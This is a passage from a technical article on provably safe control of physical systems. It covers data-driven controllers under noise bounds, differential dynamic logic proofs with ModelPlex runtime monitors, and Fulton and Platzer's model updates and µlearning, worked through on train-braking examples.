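Schoellig and colleagues show what happens when this stops being true. In their simulation, a vehicle has to reach a target position, and its controller predicts the vehicle's motion from weighted sums of recorded windows. On flat ground the vehicle is linear, and the lemma requires 51 samples. With far fewer, the controller's planning problem has no solution. With 51, the vehicle behaves just as it would under a controller with the exact model, and more data bring no improvement. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, the controller needs more data to stabilise the vehicle, and some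 error remains however much data it has. With suitable tuning, it performs close to a controller that uses the equations for flat ground, which are slightly wrong for bumpy ground.

When the data are noisy, many pairs (A, B) may fit the same record. In *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020) assume a known bound on the total noise during the experiment and nothing about its statistics. They consider the set of all pairs (A, B) that could have produced the data with noise inside the bound. The true system is in this set, but the data don't determine which member it is, so a controller is certain to stabilise it only if it stabilises every system in the set.

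To prove stability, van Waarde and colleagues look for a single energy-like function that decreases at each step, apart from the effect of new noise, for every system in the set. They call data "informative" if such a function exists for some controller, and they derive a necessary and sufficient condition for this. If the condition fails, this kind of proof is impossible with the available data. The number of unknowns in the calculation does not grow with the length of the experiment, so the method can handle large data sets.

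Fulton and Platzer's controller must also be safe under every remaining candidate model, but designers prepare the original list of candidates. Here, the set follows from the data and the assumptions of linearity and a noise bound.

### A guarantee from one observation

A machine with one state variable shows how much these assumptions contribute. Let

x⁺ = ax + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

where a is unknown and w is noise. The engineer makes one observation. From x = 1, with u = 0, the machine moves to x⁺ = 1.2. Since a must equal 1.2 − w, it lies between 1.1 and 1.3. Without control, the state would therefore tend to grow at every step.

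Now choose u = −1.2x. The next state is (a − 1.2)x + w, and since a is within 0.1 of 1.2,

|x⁺| ≤ 0.1|x| + 0.1.

From x = 2, the next state is at most 0.3 from zero, the one after that at most 0.13, and later states settle within about 0.11 of zero. If the safety property is |x| ≤ 2, a machine that starts inside that range never leaves it. This guarantee is deterministic and required only one observation.

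The guarantee depends on the noise bound, but a moderate error in the bound does limited harm. If the noise can really reach 0.2, then a may be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4, and from x = 2 the next state may be 0.6 away from zero. This is twice what the engineer expected, but the controller still stabilises the machine. A very cautious bound, such as |w| ≤ 1, makes the same observation consistent with any a from 0.2 to 2.2. No controller u = −kx is then guaranteed to stabilise the machine, because every k is at least 1 away from one end of that interval. In the terms of van Waarde and colleagues, the observation is no longer informative.

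An error about linearity can be much worse. Suppose the machine actually follows

x⁺ = 0.2x + x³ + u.

From x = 1 with u = 0, the machine moves to 1.2, which matches the observation exactly. With u = −1.2x, the next state is x³ − x. From x = 2, the machine therefore moves to 6, although the bound gave at most 0.3, and then to 210. The data were accurate and the calculation contained no mistake, but it relied on the false premise that what happened at x = 1 determines what happens at x = 2.

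Trials near zero might not reveal the problem. This controller brings the state towards zero from any starting state within about 1.41 of zero, so an engineer who checks only for that would find nothing wrong. Comparing each step with the bound is a stricter check. From x = 0.5 the machine moves to −0.375, but the bound allows a distance of at most 0.15 from zero, so the linear description must be wrong. But if a machine were exactly linear up to 1.5 and behaved differently beyond it, no amount of data from below 1.5 would expose the error.

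### What takes the place of the model

Assumptions such as linearity, noise bounds and independent sampling take the place of a model by connecting the recorded data to cases that were not recorded. Linearity extends the data to other states, a noise bound to other disturbances, and independent sampling to future trips. Each assumption is a claim about the environment, much like the statement that a train brakes at 4 m/s².

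The stronger the assumptions about the system, the less data the guarantee needs. Independent sampling places no restrictions on the physics, so a bound of one in a million takes three million trips. Linearity with a noise bound rules out nearly every way a machine could behave, and a single observation was then enough for a guarantee at every step. Designers can sometimes weaken an assumption, for instance by using certificates that tolerate some mismatch between the assumed environment and the real one, but then they have to state how large the mismatch may be. Methods that start from a model can also make these assumptions. Fulton and Platzer's Learn Linear Dynamics update, for example, assumes linearity.

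Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, investigate how little a designer can assume about a machine and still guarantee that it never leaves its safe set. The machine's state x changes continuously at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the machine drifts without control and g describes how the control input u affects it. They assume f is unknown except for some mild conditions, such as having no sudden jumps. They prove that a controller that uses only the current state cannot guarantee safety, even if g is known exactly, because at the edge of the safe set an unknown drift could overpower any action the controller takes.

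A very short history changes this, because measuring how fast the state moved under the last action gives the combined effect of drift and control a moment ago. The drift cannot have changed much since then, so the controller only has to adjust its last action enough to turn the state back. This requires knowing which directions the controls push the state in, and bounds on how strongly they push. Ray and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that turns left when someone steers left. Most engineers know that much about their machine without writing equations for its motion.

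However, the method may call for a larger correction than the machine's motors or brakes can deliver, and it requires controls that act directly on every state variable. A train does not meet the second condition, because its brakes change its position only by changing its speed. The train therefore has to start braking well before e, and the controller needs at least a lower limit on B to determine when.

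## Updating a verified model together with its proof

Designers who have a lower limit on B can model the train's motion and prove that a controller keeps the train from passing e. Fulton and Platzer's method starts with such a proof for one model. It then changes the model to allow for ways the model may be wrong, and changes the proof to match.

### A model with a safety proof

The proofs use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for machines whose software decides in steps while their physics changes continuously. Platzer published the logic from 2007 onwards. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists lane controllers for highway traffic, an elevator controller and surgical robots among the systems that researchers had studied with it by then. In this logic, a safety claim has the form

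init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

The program ctrl describes the choices open to the controller, and plant is a set of differential equations for the physical motion. The semicolon means that plant runs after ctrl, and the star means that the pair repeats any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if the machine starts in a state that satisfies init, it will satisfy safe after any number of rounds, whichever permitted choices the controller makes. The motion in a round may stop at any time, so the claim also covers every moment between two decisions.

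For the train, init requires v ≥ 0 and x + v²/2B ≤ e. The program ctrl may always set the acceleration a to −B. It may set a to A only if the train passes the earlier test for acceleration, which ensures that the train could still stop by e after speeding up for T seconds.

The plant follows x′ = v and v′ = a, where a prime marks a rate of change. It runs for at most T seconds at a time, and only while v ≥ 0. The property *safe* is x ≤ e.

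When both choices are open, ctrl doesn't determine which one the controller takes. The proof covers every way of choosing, so a learner can look for the best one and the proof still holds. Leaving the choice open also keeps proofs manageable. Platzer mentions ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system whose policy divides the possible states into half a trillion regions. Verifying it would have been infeasible without a simpler description that summarises those regions.

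Nobody can check infinitely many runs one at a time, so the proof relies on an invariant. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, give the three conditions that an invariant must meet: it follows from init, one round of control and motion preserves it, and it implies safe. For the train, the invariant is x + v²/2B ≤ e. It follows from init because init includes it, and it implies x ≤ e because v²/2B is never negative. Braking preserves it because the sum on the left then stays constant. After t seconds of acceleration the sum is

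x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/2B,

which grows with t. The test in ctrl ensures that it is still at most e when t = T, so acceleration preserves the invariant too.

No algorithm can settle every claim of this form, so developers combine manual work with automated search in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks every step of a proof. Platzer reports that the prover's correctness depends on fewer than 2,000 lines of its code. He considers the extra conditions found during a proof to be its most valuable result after the proof itself. For instance, a designer who forgot the test for acceleration could not complete the train's proof without discovering that the test was needed.

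Computers can now find some of these conditions automatically. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) applies a method for doing this to a train model based on the European Train Control System, in which the controller responds to events instead of acting at fixed intervals. The method finds that the controller can keep the train safe as long as braking immediately would stop it before e.

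### Checking the real train against the model

The proof is about equations. The ModelPlex procedure connects it to a real machine by deriving monitors, which are checks that a computer can run while the machine operates.

Mitsch and Platzer check transitions by comparing the state before a round with the state after it and testing whether the model could have produced the change. Checking x ≤ e would detect a violation only after the train has passed e. Checking the invariant is also too late, because once x + v²/2B exceeds e, braking at rate B no longer stops the train in time.

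Differential dynamic logic can express this question with angle brackets, which mean "after at least one run":

⟨ctrl; plant⟩ (x = x⁺ and v = v⁺ and a = a⁺).

Here x⁺, v⁺ and a⁺ are the values observed afterwards. Nobody can prove this formula in general, because it is false for every transition that the model forbids. ModelPlex attempts the proof anyway, by replacing each piece of the program with equivalent arithmetic, solving the differential equations and removing the remaining "there exists" and "for all" conditions. This leaves a few unproved arithmetic conditions on the observed values, which become the monitor. KeYmaera X also produces a proof that these conditions imply the original formula. All the difficult computation happens at design time, so at run time the machine only has to evaluate the arithmetic.

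The controller monitor checks a proposed action before the machine carries it out. For the train, it accepts a = −B, and it accepts a = A if the test for acceleration holds. If it rejects an action, the train brakes instead.

The model monitor checks the motion afterwards. If t seconds have passed, with t at most T, it requires

v⁺ = v + at and x⁺ = x + vt + at²/2, with v⁺ ≥ 0.

A train that brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s should be moving at 16 m/s one second later and have travelled 18 m. If it is moving at 17 m/s, the model monitor's check fails.

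This may come too late to help. Suppose the model has B = 8, greasy rails have reduced the real value to 4, and the train starts to brake 25 m before e. After one second the model predicts a speed of 12 m/s, but the train is moving at 16 m/s. The monitor detects the error at the first opportunity, but the train now needs 32 m to stop and has 7 m left.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor. Before each action, it checks whether any deviation from the model within a stated bound could break the invariant before the next decision. If so, a fail-safe action replaces the proposed one. Someone has to supply the bound. Mitsch and Platzer accept that no method can guarantee safety if the real machine may deviate from its model without limit.

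Sensor error needs a bound too. If the train's position reading can be wrong by 5 m, the controller has to assume that the train is 5 m closer to e than the reading indicates. Platzer writes that the guarantees for control are strong but assume bounded sensor errors, and that justifying such bounds is the "true challenge". The model also has to allow for normal measurement errors and variations in braking, because a monitor that accepts only exactly 16 m/s would trigger the fail-safe action almost constantly.

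The technique works on models larger than the train example. Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for four earlier case studies, including a European Train Control System model with 16 variables and symbols, whose safety proof took 193 steps. The largest proof, for a ground robot avoiding collisions, took 3,350 steps. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs from the model down to the machine code in *VeriPhy* and tried the result on commercially available robots. The proofs do not establish that the model describes the physical environment faithfully, so the monitors check this at run time.

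### Learning inside a single model

Fulton and Platzer first combined these monitors with reinforcement learning in a method called Justified Speculative Control. At each step, the method applies the model monitor to the latest transition. If the transition fits the model, the learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts; otherwise, it may choose any action. The learner then observes the result and updates its estimates as usual. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

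*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) proves that every state the learner reaches is safe if the model is accurate. The proof therefore covers exploration, whose safety the model-free methods could not guarantee. It also covers the finished policy if the designers supply a known safe policy to fall back on.

They tested the method on a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. The policy never crashed, while one trained by ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state, crashed from 10,492 of the starting states.

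But the safe policy was not very good at following the leading car. It lost the car when started from 12,375 states and followed at a steady distance when started from only 473, or under 4 per cent. Ordinary Q-learning did so from 72. The monitors prevent collisions but don't stop the car from dropping back, so keeping up was left to a simple learning algorithm.

The 2018 paper also reports a second experiment, in which the model was wrong. The simulator had a 5 per cent chance of shifting the cars' relative position by two units, which the model did not allow for. The learned policies crashed from three to seven starting states, depending on how long they were trained. This was far fewer than with ordinary Q-learning, but the guarantee no longer applied.

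Fulton and Platzer lift all restrictions when the model turns out to be false, because the proof relied on that model to identify safe actions and so no longer justifies ruling anything out. Mitsch and Platzer's fail-safe action, which for a train means braking, seems more sensible. But a driver whose car is skidding may have to release the brakes to regain control, and a controller restricted to braking could not do this. However, Fulton and Platzer's argument shows only that the forbidden actions might be safe, and gives the learner no way to tell which ones are.

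To guide the learner, Fulton and Platzer turned the model monitor from a yes-or-no check into a measure of the distance between the observed state and the model's prediction. While the car is off-model, they reward the learner for shrinking this distance, which encourages it to return to situations that the model describes. This reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 3 to 2 at a perturbation level of 5 per cent, from 18 to 16 at 25 per cent and from 41 to 34 at 50 per cent. These differences are small, and they call their experiments preliminary.

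The guarantee doesn't return when the train's behaviour fits the model again, either. Suppose the greasy stretch of track ends and the train's next transition fits the model. The method goes back to allowing only actions that the controller monitor accepts, but the train may already be too close to e to stop. The proof covers only trains that satisfy the invariant, and a train can violate the invariant even when its latest transition fits the model.

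Later work uses the same monitors with neural networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a verified set of braking and acceleration choices. Always braking would be safe, but within that set a network can learn to balance braking against other objectives.

### Changing the model and the proof together

Justified Speculative Control loses its guarantee as soon as its only model fails. Designers can avoid this by preparing other models in advance, each with its own proof, but writing every proof from scratch would take a lot of work. They can save much of that work when the models differ in only a few places.

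If the designers change the braking rate in the plant from 8 to 4 but leave the rest of the model unchanged, the safety claim becomes false. A train at 20 m/s that is 25 m from e would satisfy the old starting condition but could no longer stop in time. The braking rate also has to change in init, in the test for acceleration and in the invariant. Fulton and Platzer explain that the equations are an assumption about how the world behaves, while the control program follows from the equations and the safety property. Their updates therefore change the assumption and derive the rest from it.

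This is possible because KeYmaera X can store a proof as a script, a short program that reconstructs the proof when it runs. The script for a car that must stop before an obstacle has three instructions. It assumes the starting condition, uses the stopping-distance formula as the invariant for the loop, and runs an automatic procedure on the remaining cases. A program that edits the model can make the corresponding edits to the script and run it again.

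A verification-preserving model update is a mapping that takes a formula φ and a script e that proves φ, and returns a new formula ψ and a script f that proves ψ. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer earlier described it equivalently as a pair of mappings, one for the model and one for the proof. KeYmaera X checks the new proof, so a badly written update can fail to produce a theorem but cannot produce a false one.

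The formal definition is weaker than the name suggests, since it requires only that f proves ψ. An update that changed the train's safety property from x ≤ e to x ≤ e + 100 would qualify. Fulton and Platzer's description in the text also requires the update to preserve the original safety properties, which rules this out. Anyone who writes a new update needs to follow both the definition and the description.

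### The library of updates

The simplest update is parameter instantiation. A proof that treats the braking rate B as a symbol holds for every positive B, so replacing B with 4 in both the formula and the proof script gives a proof for B = 4. Designers can therefore use one symbolic proof to produce separate models for wet rails, dry rails and as many other cases as they want. An automatic version identifies which variables are parameters and uses the starting conditions to restrict their values, for example by rejecting a negative braking rate.

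Another update replaces worst-case bounds with approximations. Safety models often assume that a quantity always has its worst possible value, which makes proofs easier and controllers overcautious. For example, suppose drag slows a coasting train so that its speed after t seconds is v·e^(−kt), where e here is the mathematical constant and k measures the drag. A simple model might assume that the speed stays at v. A series expansion gives the closer bound

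v(1 − kt + (kt)²/2).

When kt = 0.5, the true speed is 0.607v and the new bound is 0.625v, so the model overestimates the speed by 3 per cent instead of 65. Stopping the series one term earlier gives 0.5v, which underestimates the speed and would make the controller unsafe. The update therefore adds steps to the proof script to establish that each approximation is an upper or lower bound, as required. This update is meant to make the controller less cautious, whereas a change of braking rate is meant to prepare it for new conditions.

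The disturbance update allows for imperfect brakes and outside forces by adding a noise term to the equations. For the train, v′ = a becomes v′ = a + w, where w is a forward push, from a slope or the wind, that may take any value from 0 to d. Braking at rate B is then certain to slow the train only at rate B − d, so the stopping condition becomes

x + v²/2(B − d) ≤ e.

With B = 4 and d = 1, a train at 20 m/s needs 400/6 = 66.7 m to stop, up from 50 m. Accelerating also requires a larger margin, because the push adds to the speed the train gains before the controller can brake. With T = 1 and A = 1, the required clear track rises from about 76 m to about 102 m.

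The proof changes too. While the train brakes, x grows at rate v, and v²/2(B − d) shrinks at rate v(B − w)/(B − d), which is at least v because w is at most d. Their sum was constant in the original proof. It can now decrease but never increase, so the argument still works. The model monitor also becomes more tolerant. After one second of braking from 20 m/s, it accepts any speed from 16 to 17 m/s, while the original accepted only 16.

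The stopping distance grows quickly with d. From 20 m/s, it is 100 m for d = 2 and 200 m for d = 3. At d = 4, the disturbance can cancel the brakes completely, and no distance is enough. Fulton and Platzer's version of the model therefore requires the largest disturbance to be smaller than B.

Fulton and Platzer combined the disturbance update with parameter instantiation in another simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which the car's acceleration was multiplied by an unknown factor that could change between episodes. Their system, which chooses among the resulting models at run time, had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes. Justified Speculative Control, which uses a single model, had 204 more crashes. The comparison shows how much it helps to prepare for the right kind of error, since they designed the experiment so that the true model was among the candidates.

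A different kind of update makes a static obstacle move. A robot may not be able to tell whether an object ahead is a post or a person, so its designers might want one model in which the object stands still and another in which it moves. One update in the library gives a fixed point equations for motion in a circle. Circular motion around the origin can be written as

x′ = −y, y′ = x,

where x and y are now the obstacle's coordinates. Under these equations, x² + y² never changes. The update adds this kind of fact to the proof script, and it changes the controller so that the robot keeps its distance from the whole circle instead of from one point. An obstacle first seen at (3, 4), for instance, might later be anywhere on a circle of radius 5. The robot then doesn't need to predict where on the circle the obstacle will be, but it gives up space that is empty most of the time. The proof also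 does not cover a person who leaves the circle.

The last update, Learn Linear Dynamics, needs no initial model, only data from earlier runs and a safety property. It searches exhaustively through a space of possible differential equations for ones that fit the data, computes a controller from their solutions, and returns a complete safety claim with a proof script. It works only for linear equations whose solutions the prover can handle with a decision procedure for arithmetic.

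Learn Linear Dynamics fits the definition of an update poorly, because it takes no formula or proof as input. It belongs with the data-only methods. KeYmaera X can verify that the controller is safe for the learned equations, but not that the equations hold outside the range of the data, which was also the problem with the machine that looked linear near x = 1. The method of van Waarde and colleagues protects against every linear system that fits the data within a noise bound, whereas Learn Linear Dynamics produces only one set of equations that fits. Designers who want a margin for error have to add it themselves, perhaps with the disturbance update.

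### Which models the updates can reach

Without updates, the safety guarantee requires the designers' original set M to contain an accurate model m*. Updates relax this requirement. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer assume only that M contains some model m₀ from which a finite sequence of updates leads to m*:

uₙ(… u₁(u₀(m₀)) …) = m*.

The designers don't have to know which updates lead to m* or in what order. They apply every available update to every available model, then do the same to the results, and stop at a depth chosen in advance. The sequence that leads to m* must therefore be no longer than that depth. Whether designers can expect to meet this condition depends on how well they can anticipate their model's errors.

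Depth matters because errors can occur together. Suppose the initial train model has B = 8. One update lowers B to 4 for greasy rails, and another adds a push of up to 1 m/s² for downhill track. At a depth of one, the candidates are the initial model, the greasy-rail model and the downhill model, with stopping distances from 20 m/s of 25 m, 50 m and about 29 m. A controller that is safe under all three models starts braking 50 m before e. But on greasy rails that also run downhill, the train slows at only 3 m/s², so it passes e at 10 m/s and stops 16.7 m beyond it. The designers had thought of both problems, but no candidate included both changes. At a depth of two, one does, so the controller starts braking 66.7 m before e.

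The number of candidates grows quickly with depth. Five updates applied to one model give 5 new models, applying all five to each of those gives 25, and a third round gives 125. Together with the initial model, this makes up to

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156.

A fourth round would bring the total to 781. Some of these models will be duplicates, since lowering B and then adding a push gives the same model as adding the push first. If order never mattered, three rounds would give 56 different models. But an update such as parameter instantiation can produce a separate model for each value the designers want to include, which increases the number again.

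Each model needs its own proof and monitors, so Fulton and Platzer recommend applying updates at design time, although they say run-time updates are possible and sometimes make sense. A longer list of models also makes the controller more cautious at first, because its actions must be safe under every model that observations have not yet ruled out.

If observations rule out every model on the list, Fulton and Platzer suggest, as a last resort, looking for a model that fits the data even if nobody has proved a controller safe for it. The machine may still behave reasonably, but it has no safety guarantee, as with Justified Speculative Control after its only model has failed.

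## Acting safely while several models remain possible

Suppose the designers have proved a controller safe for three models of the train, with B equal to 4, 6 and 8 m/s², but don't know which model describes today's rails. Fulton and Platzer handle this with model update learning, or µlearning. The controller keeps a list of feasible models (those that no observation has yet contradicted) and takes only actions that are safe under every model on the list.

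### One round of µlearning

µlearning puts a loop around an ordinary reinforcement learner. Each round of the algorithm that Fulton and Platzer give has five steps:

1. The algorithm discards every model whose model monitor rejects the last transition. (In the first round there is no transition to check.)
2. It keeps only the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining models accept.
3. The learner chooses one of these actions.
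4. The machine carries out the action and observes the new state and the reward.
5. The learner updates its estimates.

The loop changes only the list of actions on offer, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. For a train at 20 m/s, with T = 1 s and A = 1 m/s² as before, the three models give these figures:

| Model | Stopping distance | Clear track needed to accelerate | Speed after braking for 1 s |
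|---|---|---|---|
| B = 4 | 50 m | 76 m | 16 m/s |
| B = 6 | 33.3 m | 57 m | 14 m/s |
| B = 8 | 25 m | 48 m | 12 m/s |

Suppose B is really 6 and the train is 58 m from e. The models with B = 6 and B = 8 permit acceleration, but the model with B = 4 does not, so the learner can only brake. One second later the train has travelled 17 m and slowed to 14 m/s. The models with B = 4 and B = 8 predicted 16 and 12 m/s, so the algorithm discards both. The train now has 41 m left. With B = 6 it needs about 33 m to accelerate safely from 14 m/s, so the learner may speed up again. If B = 4 were still possible, the train would need about 43 m and the learner would have to keep braking.

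Before this braking test, the train had to keep 50 m clear at 20 m/s, the stopping distance under the most cautious model. Afterwards 33.3 m is enough. Discarding a model never rules out an action that was allowed before, because each action then has to be safe under fewer models. But it doesn't always allow new actions. Discarding only B = 8 would have allowed none, since every action that is safe with B = 4 is also safe with B = 8.

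For this to work, the models must share a list of actions. If one model's control program set the acceleration to −4 and another's set it to −8, no way of braking would pass both controller monitors. The action therefore has to be the command "brake", and the equations of motion have to contain the resulting rate. The models also need a clock that restarts with every decision. Without it, a speed of 14 m/s fits all three models, because a train with B = 4 reaches it after 1.5 seconds and one with B = 8 after 0.75.

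### Why the machine stays safe

Fulton and Platzer prove that a machine controlled in this way is safe in every state it reaches, both during and after learning. The proof requires that one model on the starting list is accurate and that, in every state the machine reaches, at least one action is safe under all the models still on the list.

The accurate model, m*, allows every transition that the environment produces, so its model monitor never rejects one and the algorithm never discards m*. Since m* is always on the list, every action the learner takes has passed the controller monitor of m*. In each round, m* therefore permits both the action and the motion that follows it. The safety proof for m* covers any number of such rounds, so the machine satisfies the safety property after every round.

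This argument doesn't depend on the wrong models, which can make the controller more cautious but never less safe, provided some action remains available. The machine does have to start in a state that meets the starting condition of m*, a requirement missing from the paper's definitions. For example, a train that is 20 m from e and moving at 20 m/s when the algorithm takes over will pass e whichever models are on the list.

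The guarantee that m* stays on the list also requires its monitor to accept everything the model allows. ModelPlex guarantees the converse, that the model allows everything its monitor accepts. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer mention that some monitors derived this way are conservative and raise false alarms. In µlearning, a single false alarm from the monitor of m* permanently removes the accurate model, and the theorem then no longer applies. A faulty speed reading could have the same effect.

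Some recent safety filters use a similar loop with a less abrupt test. *LBA-CBF* (2026) describes a filter that starts with a finite bank of candidate models, such as a grid of parameter values. It scores each candidate by how well it explains the most recent transitions and retains the plausible ones. Among the control inputs that meet a safety condition under every retained model, it then picks the one closest to the ordinary controller's input. Scoring by recent transitions suits a train that runs from dry rails onto greasy ones, where µlearning might already have discarded B = 4. However, the filter is safe only if a good enough model scores well when the filter chooses an input.

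A robot predicting another agent's behaviour can use probabilities instead. The filter in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the other agent and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action it observes. An earlier safety result for such filters assumes what the paper calls the Inference Hypothesis, which requires that at every step the robot has given at least a minimum probability to some hypothesis consistent with what the other agent actually does.

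This condition is weaker than Fulton and Platzer's premise in one respect, because different hypotheses can meet it at different steps. But learning can make the condition fail. For example, ten minutes of polite driving may lower the probability of the hypothesis "this driver is aggressive" below the minimum just before the driver cuts in. The paper develops an algorithm with a probabilistic guarantee that does not rely on this condition.

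### The cost of satisfying every model

The premise that a safe action is always available holds for the train, because every model permits braking. Other machines may have no action that every model permits. For example, a car approaching a fork might have two models on its list. In one, something blocks the left branch just past the fork, and in the other, something blocks the right. Each model permits the car to keep its speed, since one branch is open, so both controller monitors accept driving on. At the fork, the car is going too fast to stop. The first model now permits only a right turn and the second only a left turn, so step 2 of the loop leaves no action.

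Both safety proofs are correct, but each shows only that the car can stay safe if its own model is true, not that one way of driving is safe under both models. A controller designed for the two models together would slow down before the fork. µlearning does not look ahead for conflicts between models, so the designers have to rule them out, most simply by finding one fallback action that is safe under every model.

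Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to find a joint controller when the states and actions are finite. A multi-environment Markov decision process is a set of Markov decision processes with the same states and actions but different transition rules, and the task is to find one policy that succeeds in all of them. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) treats the case where the policy must reach a target with probability one. Its rule for updating the list of possible environments is the same as in µlearning. After each transition, only the environments in which that transition was possible stay on the list.

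The policy may have to act differently for each set of environments that could remain, and n environments have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. That is about a million for 20 environments and about 10⁴⁷ for the 156 models that three rounds of five updates can produce. Most of these sets may never occur, as in the train example, where one second of braking cuts three models to one. But van der Vegt and colleagues prove that in some problems every successful policy needs memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments.

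*A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) extends the analysis to safety. For any fixed number of environments, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a policy exists that stays safe with probability one. When the number of environments is part of the input, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with polynomial memory, but the known algorithms may take exponential time. It is still easier than the general problem in which the controller cannot observe the full state, because once an observation rules out an environment, that environment stays ruled out.

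µlearning avoids this computation. At each step it only evaluates one formula per model and action, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the list. In exchange, it assumes that a safe action will always be available, which is the part that is hard to establish when models conflict.

Satisfying every model also lowers performance. Fulton and Platzer call the requirement "often restrictive" because a single pessimistic model can rule out an action. Feng and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation based on the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, where an approaching aircraft either follows the system's rules for avoiding a collision or may do anything. A controller that could work out which kind of aircraft it was facing earned an average return of 6.6, while one that always had to allow for the worse kind earned 4.5, and neither crashed. A learner with no shield earned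 6.7 after training, but it crashed nearly a thousand times while learning and an average of 25 times in later tests.

### Choosing actions that rule models out

The learner can't learn about the train's brakes while accelerating, because all three models predict the same speed. The basic version of µlearning leaves it to chance whether the learner takes actions that distinguish the models. If the learner brakes only when it has to, it will first find out about B when the clear track ahead falls below the distance that the model with B = 4 requires for accelerating, about 76 m at 20 m/s.

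Fulton and Platzer therefore add an active version. Reinforcement learners usually balance exploring new actions against exploiting those that have worked well, and the active version also chooses actions to eliminate models. Each model has a function that predicts the next state from the current state, an action and a length of time. With a set probability, the elimination rate r, the algorithm chooses an action for which the models' predictions differ. It considers only actions that are safe under every feasible model, so the safety theorem covers these choices too.

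They prove that, with probability one, the list eventually contains only the accurate model if three conditions hold: the accurate model is on the list, the number of actions is finite, and, for each wrong model, every state has an action that is safe under all models and would expose that model as wrong.

The proof counts successful experiments. With k wrong models on the list, and a chance r at each step of removing at least one, a wrong model can survive n steps only if fewer than k of the steps removed anything. The probability of that is at most

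Σ C(n, j) · rʲ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where j runs from 0 to k − 1 and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n steps succeeded. The sum in the published proof lacks the factor C(n, j), which makes convergence look faster than it is. For two wrong models and r = 0.1, the printed sum gives 14 per cent after 20 steps and the corrected one gives 39 per cent. After 50 steps the corrected figure is 3.4 per cent. The theorem is unaffected, because both sums tend to zero as n grows.

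The condition that every state must offer a safe and revealing action is so demanding that even the train fails to meet it. When the train is standing still, braking leaves it at rest and accelerating produces the same speed under every model. The first braking from a reasonable speed will still identify B, so the condition is stricter than it needs to be here. But Fulton and Platzer show with a counterexample that something like it is necessary.

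In the counterexample, a variable x must never fall below zero. The controller sets x to 1 or 0, and x then changes at a rate F. The three models are F = 0, F = 5 and F = x. If the controller sets x to 1, the models predict values of 1, 6 and about 2.7 after one second, so one observation identifies the right model. If it sets x to 0, they predict 0, 5 and 0. Suppose the truth is F = 0 and the controller sets x to 0. The observation rules out F = 5, so the experiment counts as successful. But F = 0 and F = x always make the same predictions from x = 0, and the controller can set x to 1 only at time zero, so it can never find out which of them is right.

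An experimenter who plans further ahead can avoid this. *Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles* (2017) looks for a "separating input", a sequence of control inputs after which any possible observation fits only one model, whatever values the uncertain quantities take. It picks the lowest-cost sequence that does this, and applies the method to cars that have to infer other drivers' intentions.

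Suppose the train's speed readings can be wrong by up to 1.5 m/s. After one second of braking from 20 m/s, the reading could be between 14.5 and 17.5 m/s if B = 4, and between 12.5 and 15.5 m/s if B = 6. A reading of 15 m/s rules out B = 8 but fits both of the others, so the train still has to keep 50 m clear. After two seconds the true speeds would be 12, 8 and 4 m/s, far enough apart for any reading to identify the model. Braking for two seconds is therefore a separating input, unlike braking for one second. The longer test delays the train more, since a train with B = 6 slows to 8 m/s instead of 14 m/s.

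A learner can also discover the value of an experiment from its reward. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, a robot has to cross a river at night but doesn't know where the bridge is. It can see the bridge only from nearby and with its lamp on. The robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge, although no rule required it to experiment. Its average return was 4.2, against −5.0 for a robot whose shield could not use what the lamp revealed.

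### The simulated tests

Fulton and Platzer compared µlearning with Justified Speculative Control in a cruise-control simulation of 1,000 episodes, each at most 100 steps long. An unknown factor p multiplied the car's acceleration commands. They drew p at random for each episode and kept it fixed throughout. Justified Speculative Control crashed 204 times, or about once every five episodes, while µlearning never crashed. µlearning also earned a substantially higher total reward, which they show only as a curve.

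Justified Speculative Control is a weak baseline here because its single model leaves out p. A controller that always assumes the worst value of p would have been a more informative comparison. It would not have crashed either, and the difference in reward would have shown how much reward the car gains by discarding models.

The other test had two stages. A car first had to get through an intersection with another car in it, and then avoid a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The pedestrian might walk along the pavement indefinitely or step into the crosswalk at some point along its width. When the car finished the first stage, the algorithm restored the full list of models. Fulton and Platzer show that this is safe if every state in which one stage can end is a safe starting state for any stage that can follow. A car that left the intersection too fast and too close to the crosswalk would violate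 this condition.

They give no figures for this task, but it shows a limit of experimentation. A pedestrian walking along the pavement is consistent with both models until they reach the far edge of the crosswalk. The car can do nothing to find out sooner which model is right, so it must remain able to stop.

The same condition applies to a train that restores its list of models for each new stretch of track. Restoring the list is sensible if the rails may have changed, since a model that was wrong on the last stretch may be right on the next. But a train moving at 20 m/s must have 50 m of clear track when it restores the list. If it restores B = 4 when it is 40 m from e, and the rails are that greasy, it can no longer stop in time.

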